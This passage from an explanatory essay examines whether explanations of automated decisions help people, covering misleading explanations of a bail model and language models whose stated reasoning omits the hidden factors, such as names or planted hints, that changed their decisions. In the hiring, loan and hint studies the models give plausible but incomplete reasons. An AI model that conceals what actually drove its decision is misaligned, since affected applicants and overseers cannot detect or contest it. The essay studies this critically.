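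The same problem affects trust, which is warranted when the system deserves it. An explanation that raises trust in good and bad systems alike does nothing to make that trust warranted. To find out whether an explanation helps people tell good systems from bad ones, researchers have to test it on a system they know is bad, or compare it with an explanation that has no content.

### Empty explanations

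The idea of testing empty explanations comes from a psychology experiment at a library photocopier. Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask people who were about to use the machine if the researcher could go first to copy five pages. When the researcher gave no reason, 60 percent agreed, compared with 94 percent when the researcher claimed to be "in a rush". But 93 percent also agreed when the researcher said only that they had to make copies, which added no information to the request.

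Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who got no explanations chose the salad. Four of the ten who got real explanations chose it, as did four of the ten who got empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Average trust was similar with both kinds of explanation, and higher than with none.

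This is weak evidence, because each group had only ten people, all with a background in IT, and only a lunch was at stake. The German experiment is much stronger, and there the real cause did far better than the empty reason. For important public decisions, empty reasons still have some effect but don't seem to work as well as real ones. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. The Dublin researchers compared theirs only with none, so some of the rise in trust may have come from receiving any explanation, even an empty one.

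### Misleading explanations

Misleading explanations are more dangerous than empty ones because they give people specific reasons to trust a bad system. For *How do I fool you?* (2019), Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to help judges decide on bail. The students most wanted it to use past jail terms and missed court dates, and they objected most to race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students most wanted.

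Next, 41 of the students saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9% |
| An explanation that included race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation that included none of these four | 70% |
| An explanation that included jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

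All three explanations matched the model's output for at least 97 percent of defendants. The two misleading ones could do so without mentioning race because they used proxies for it, so checking how often an explanation agrees with the model would not have exposed either one.

These groups had only about ten people each, but the differences between them are very large. Students who read that the model used race rejected it almost every time, which contradicts the claim that explanations persuade people whatever their content. The other students could not object to the use of race because nobody had told them about it.

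Another six students could explore several explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. A sample of six proves little, but the result supports letting people ask a model their own questions instead of giving them one fixed explanation.

An explanation can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) demonstrated this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, with a model that predicted that every Black male law graduate would fail the bar exam and every other graduate would pass. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8 percent of the time, so the model's accuracy of 93.7 percent was less impressive than it sounds.

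The researchers showed 83 people eight graduates' profiles with the model's predictions. One group saw little else. Another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the graduate's scores and short profiles of similar graduates. These short profiles showed real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

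People who saw everything agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent in the other groups, and trusted it more than those who saw the least. When they got a prediction wrong, they had also more often followed the model. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Both groups with extra information rated the model fairer towards different races, but differences on the other fairness questions were too small to rule out chance. Nobody worked out exactly how the model made its decisions.

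Extra detail probably did harm by making the model seem more sensible than it was. People who see a graduate's grades and class rank next to a prediction naturally assume that the model used them. Institutions can accidentally create that impression by listing all the data they hold about someone. A letter that states which data did not affect the decision would at least correct that impression.

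Misleading explanations don't always persuade. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had done well or badly in the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible but false explanations of an AI's predictions. *My, my, how can I resist you?* reports that fewer people followed the AI when it gave these explanations than when it gave none. Participants tended to go with their own intuition. Most people have opinions about pop songs, and an explanation they disagreed with may have put them off. They are less likely to have their own view of how a bail model should weigh 37 facts about a defendant.

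### Is the effort itself a form of respect?

Defenders of explanations can reply that it isn't irrational to trust an institution more because it explains itself. An institution that takes the trouble to explain a decision treats the recipient as someone who is owed an answer. The Dublin finding about respect and the Dutch police researchers' suggestion about effort both support this. If people value respect for its own sake, an explanation can do them some good even when it doesn't help them challenge the decision.

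This is a good defence of a caseworker who goes through the file with an applicant, but a weaker one of an automated letter. An office can add the same sentence about "applicable regulations" to a million refusals without extra work, so recipients who take it as a sign of effort are mistaken. And an explanation that hides the role of race is disrespectful however much work went into it. A fairer test of respect is whether the institution gives people information they could use against it, even if that leads to more appeals.

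### What imagined cases cannot show

Participants in a vignette experiment lose nothing when the imaginary court rules against them. They haven't waited months for the decision or paid a lawyer, and they can say they would appeal without having to do it. Real appeals take time and money, so fewer people would go through with one than say they would, and a good explanation might have less effect on those angry enough to try.

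Vignettes also leave out the main way an explanation exposes an error. The refused loan applicant could recognise that a missed payment was recorded in error, but someone imagining being her could not. Explanations that make participants less likely to appeal an imagined decision could therefore make some people more likely to appeal a real one, and a vignette study would not detect this.

Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them. Evaluators had instead asked the staff who operated the tools.

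One of the few field studies comes from finance. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) examined how people responded to real investment recommendations and concluded that explanations based on a customer's profile were "not a universal lever for adherence". Phone users and first-time users were more likely to accept the recommendation than desktop users and returning users. This is only a correlation, but using a phone is not a reason to trust an investment plan. The finding suggests that surveys, in which participants are told to read a text and reflect on it, may exaggerate how closely customers read explanations.

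### Officials who use the system

Officials also receive explanations, which are supposed to help them catch the system's mistakes. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested this with 124 Dutch police officers in *'Just like I thought'*. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each had to choose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI recommended one of the two places, sometimes with a reason. For the robbery, it might recommend a spot near the motorway and explain that robbers often escape that way.

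The researchers had learned from interviews which place officers would normally choose. The table shows average trust in the recommendation on a seven-point scale.

| Recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matched officers' usual judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched what they already thought. Explanations made no statistically significant difference, although a larger study might detect a small one. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

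This is reassuring if the system is wrong and the officer is right, but if they share a mistake, the officer will see the advice as confirmation. Amsterdam's caseworkers and the model in its pilot both wrongly flagged women more often than men, so a caseworker reviewing the model's flags might have found nothing odd about them. An unbiased system would not necessarily help either if officials ignore it whenever it contradicts them.

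People without strong views of their own may rely on the system too much. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people sorted items by price with help from a fallible AI, and some saw which features had influenced its answer. The researchers focused mainly on people who switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one.

Explanations had opposing effects on this kind of error. They made the AI seem more transparent, which in itself went with fewer wrong switches. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both of these went with more wrong switches. There was no comparable effect on how often people accepted correct advice that would have fixed their own mistakes. The study randomized only the explanations, so the relationships among these perceptions and the switches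 are correlations. The shift in responsibility is still worrying for public offices, where laws often depend on a human taking responsibility for the final decision.

Professional experience may protect officials against over-reliance, as it seems to have done with the police, but the recruiters in Buijsman's example were professionals too, and they chose worse with the more accurate model. To test whether explanations help its staff, an office could slip some cases with known errors into their normal work and count how many they catch with and without an explanation. Asking staff whether they find the explanations helpful would not be a reliable test, since people in the bar exam experiment were most satisfied with the explanation that misled them most.

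## Language models that state their own reasons

Researchers wrote most of the explanations in those experiments by hand. An institution that uses a language model can have the model write them instead. The model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, so if a lender gives it an application and asks for a decision with reasons, it generates both this way.

When a language model writes that a missed payment led to a refusal, nothing has tested whether the payment made a difference. By contrast, a points table is the calculation itself, and LIME and SHAP, despite their faults, change the inputs and record what the model does. Because it was trained on human writing, a language model can produce the kind of reason that usually accompanies a refusal, whether or not that reason matches the computation.

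A language model's stated reasons can influence its answer only if it writes them first, because each new word depends on all the text so far. Reasoning written before the answer is called a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones. But the answer also depends on the whole application, including the applicant's name, which can change the answer without ever appearing in the reasoning.

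### One résumé, two names

Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this on hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave 111 real résumés from IT workers to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and asked whether to interview each person. They submitted each résumé several times, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination, one of which also explicitly prohibited favouring disadvantaged groups.

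The warnings worked when the prompt contained little else, and interview rates differed by at most about 2 percentage points. Then the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral's model recommended Black candidates 11 points more often than White candidates with the same résumés. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps between women and men were generally smaller. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates and women, even after the researchers deleted everything about diversity from Meta's text.

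Asking the three companies' models to give a sentence or two of reasoning before answering removed the racial gap. The gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or sex.

They also looked at the longer reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, which recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often in one setting. For 63 résumés, changing the name or pronouns reversed the decision, but the reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

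One of these résumés belonged to someone with about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military. The model recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, with reasoning that listed the military background as a concern and described the skills as transferable. It recommended rejection when the name was Todd Baker, with reasoning that listed the same strengths but gave more weight to the military background and the lack of experience at a modern technology company. Chance could explain the difference in a single pair like this, but not a consistent gap across many résumés.

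If Baker had received that reasoning in a rejection letter, he would have found nothing false in it, because his experience was mostly military. He could have argued that this shouldn't matter, but he couldn't have known that it had mattered less for someone else.

### Editing out race and sex

The researchers could still find race and sex inside the models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks looked for a pattern in these numbers that tracked race, and another that tracked sex, and then neutralised both. For race, the method works like this at each layer:

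1. Run short invented scenarios through the model, some about people with typically White names and others about people with typically Black names. Average the activations for each group to get r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, and scale the list to a length of 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Measure how far each average lies along that direction and take the midpoint: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
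4. When the model processes a résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results, which measures how far one list lies along the other.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, which varied equally, and the averages were (5, 6) and (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The two averages lie 7.8 and 2.8 along this direction, and the midpoint is 5.3. If a résumé produces (6, 4) with a White name and (3, 0) with a Black name, the edit moves both to (5.1, 2.8), so later calculations give the same result for both. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the edit rarely makes the two versions identical, but it makes them much more alike.

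The edit reduced the gaps in all four models the researchers could modify, usually to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, the models had favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory, a preference that removing names from applications would not have prevented.

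The table shows what else changed. The interview rates come from the realistic setting, and the last column gives scores on a general knowledge test.

| Model | Interview rate, before and after | Knowledge score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.2% → 69.5% |

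Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias. This explanation is hard to believe for the smallest model, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. Bringing White candidates up to the rate for Black candidates would raise the overall rate by only half the gap between the two groups. The edit probably changed something else about how that model judged résumés.

An employer also needs access to a model's activations to do any of this. Companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have that access, so they would depend on the developer. The edit makes Baker's name less likely to count against him, which probably matters more to him than a better explanation, which the edit doesn't provide.

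### Hidden reasons in loans and admissions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026) automated the search for factors that affect a language model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasoning. Their program suggests possible factors, writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor, and compares the decisions. It reports a factor if changing that factor makes a statistically significant difference to the decisions and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

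Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, the hidden effects of race and sex were about 3 to 5 points, and again favoured women and people with Black-sounding names. In loans, two of Google's Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone. Nobody had tested for that effect on these tasks before.

In one experiment, adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve loans 3.7 percentage points more often. The model's reasoning mentioned religion in only 12 percent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying when it refused the loan, and as outweighed by good credit when it approved the loan. If an American lender copied this reasoning into an adverse action notice, the refused borrower would get a specific and familiar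 reason, but the notice would omit the fact that had reversed the decision.

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast produced fewer hidden effects than most of the others, partly because its reasoning mentioned demographics so often. It brought up one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan cases it sometimes described such facts as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count even a denial as a mention, so a model can do well on this test while race still affects its decisions.

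The direction of the bias may also change. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent 24,024 pairs of applications to each of 14 models and found that racial bias had reversed between older and newer generations. Only one of the models favoured White-sounding names. An employer that updates its model could therefore get a different bias without changing its instructions. These experiments also don't show how any particular hiring product behaves. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

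### Planted hints

Hiring decisions have no correct answers, so researchers often study faithfulness with exam questions. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

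*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this approach to work by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, who found that suggested answers and similar cues swayed models without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Models' stated reasoning can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models giving the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time.

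Young repeated the hint test on 12 models that anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of these cases, ranging from 40 to 90 percent across models. The rate was 79 percent when the hint supposedly came from a stolen answer key, but 36 percent when it was an answer the model had supposedly chosen before.

These figures are much higher than those from 2025, but they don't show that models improved that much. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39 to 75 percent. Young's hints were more explicit, and the software that judged the reasoning used a broader definition of a mention. Judging the same answers by a different method raised Young's overall rate from 70 to 83 percent. Comparisons within Young's study are safer. DeepSeek's newer model did better than R1 (90 against 75 percent), as did the newer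 of two Qwen models compared with the older one (68 against 56 percent).

The more important finding for institutions is that, by a rough keyword count, the reasoning before the answer mentioned the hint about 87 percent of the time, but the answer a user would see mentioned it only 29 percent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A refused applicant would normally receive text like the answer, so an institution that keeps only the refusal letter could be discarding the better evidence.

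### Do stated reasons help predict a model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests stop being useful once models learn to ignore hints. That has not happened yet with Young's models, whose answers followed the hints between 20 and 45 percent of the time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues propose measuring how well an explanation helps people predict the model's other decisions. If a model refuses someone a loan and gives a missed payment as the reason, a reader should be better able to predict what it would do with a similar applicant who had paid on time.

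They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Other language models tried to predict each model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The score is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the explanation removes 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent, of the errors. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. They were 2 to 4 points higher when a model explained its own answers than when a different model that had given the same answers wrote the explanations. This is good evidence that a model's explanations of its own answers contain some information about that model, beyond a plausible story anyone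 could have written.

But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It kept the car going straight and cited a principle of not intervening. When the men and women switched places, it swerved into the men.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether current tests suit language models, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues measured this inconsistency in two models by asking each question many times. Even with it, a perfect predictor could have achieved gains of 78 percent for one model and 91 percent for the other. The explanations achieved only about 35 percent, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

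This favourable result is compatible with the hiring experiments. If changing a name would reverse 4 decisions in 100, an explanation that covers everything except race could still predict the other 96. It would score very well without helping the four people affected.

It is hard to say that faithfulness has improved in general. Mayne and colleagues found that larger models did better within some model families, but they saw no clear trend among the leading commercial models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal scores have been improving, while OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less faithful than an earlier model in some scenarios. It also reports that no leading developer publishes a full set of tests.

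### Invented duties and unseen summaries

Governments have begun to use language models in decisions about people. In February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist working at McMaster University. Powell (2026), who answers readers' immigration questions in Jamaica's *Gleaner*, reports that the refusal letter said her job duties did not match the requirements, but the duties it described were not hers.

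The letter came with a notice that the department had used generative AI to support its work on the application. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes the *Toronto Star*, which believed this was the first refusal letter to include such a notice. The notice also said that an officer had verified all generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision. Adé's lawyer thought the software had "hallucinated my client's job description" and wondered how any human could have made the decision. An officer who had compared the letter with her application should have noticed the error, so the assurance of verification seems to have meant little in her case.

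Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses language models at an earlier stage. One tool helps caseworkers search asylum policy, and another summarises the interview in which a person explains why they fled. Illingworth (2026) writes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of the 203 summaries staff checked, or 22 percent, failed. Asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary. Neither tool is on the government's public register of algorithms.

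*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that obtained internal documents, says that the Home Office doesn't tell people when it summarises their case this way. It also reports that the department's experts checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries from April to July 2026. If 22 percent of all summaries had such faults, about 220 in every 1,000 would be faulty, and the experts would catch fewer than one of them. Caseworkers might catch more, but only if they went back to the transcript, and the summaries are meant to save them from reading it.

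The Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make every decision and that the tools only help them navigate records and policy. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the borders inspector has asked the campaigners for more information while choosing what to inspect next year. A mistake in a summary could be worse for an asylum seeker than one in a refusal letter. Adé could see that the duties weren't hers, but a caseworker who relies on a wrong summary may write a logical refusal based on something the person never said.

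If Canadian courts treat language models as they treated Chinook, they will judge the officer's reasons, not the software. Karas and Asadi explain that an applicant who blames a tool has to show how it affected the decision in their own case. Adé could point to the duties in her letter, but someone in Todd Baker's position would have no evidence to cite, because the effect of his name shows up only when somebody resubmits the résumé under a different name.

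### Officials rationalise too

Defenders of language models can fairly reply that people also give reasons that are not their real ones. Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and presumably none of them wrote down the applicant's sex as the reason. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said afterwards that the COMPAS score had made no difference, and nobody could test that claim. The legal test is whether the stated reasons are lawful and fit the evidence, and it has never required access to an official's thoughts. A court can apply that test whether a person or a language model wrote the reasons.

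This is enough for some errors. In November 2026, *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reported that a judge of Canada's Federal Court had held that relying on a nonexistent legal citation undermined a decision to take away a man's refugee status. A careless person can produce such a citation as easily as a language model can, and the remedy should be the same in both cases.

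Checking the reasons doesn't work when they are true but incomplete, as Baker's were. An employer can instead test a language model by giving it the same file under different names, thousands of times, before rejecting anyone. The same test wouldn't be reliable with a caseworker, who would remember the file. A regulator that asked for the results would learn more about discrimination than it could from reading the letters.

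Language models may also make it harder to detect when an official has decided a case without reading the evidence. In *Safarian*, standard phrases in the officer's notes helped to raise doubts about whether the officer had considered the applicant's evidence. Specific detail in a refusal letter used to be a sign that somebody had read the application, but a language model can refer to every document in a file even if no official has opened any of them. A court would need other evidence that an official had read the file, such as the model's draft alongside the version the officer signed.
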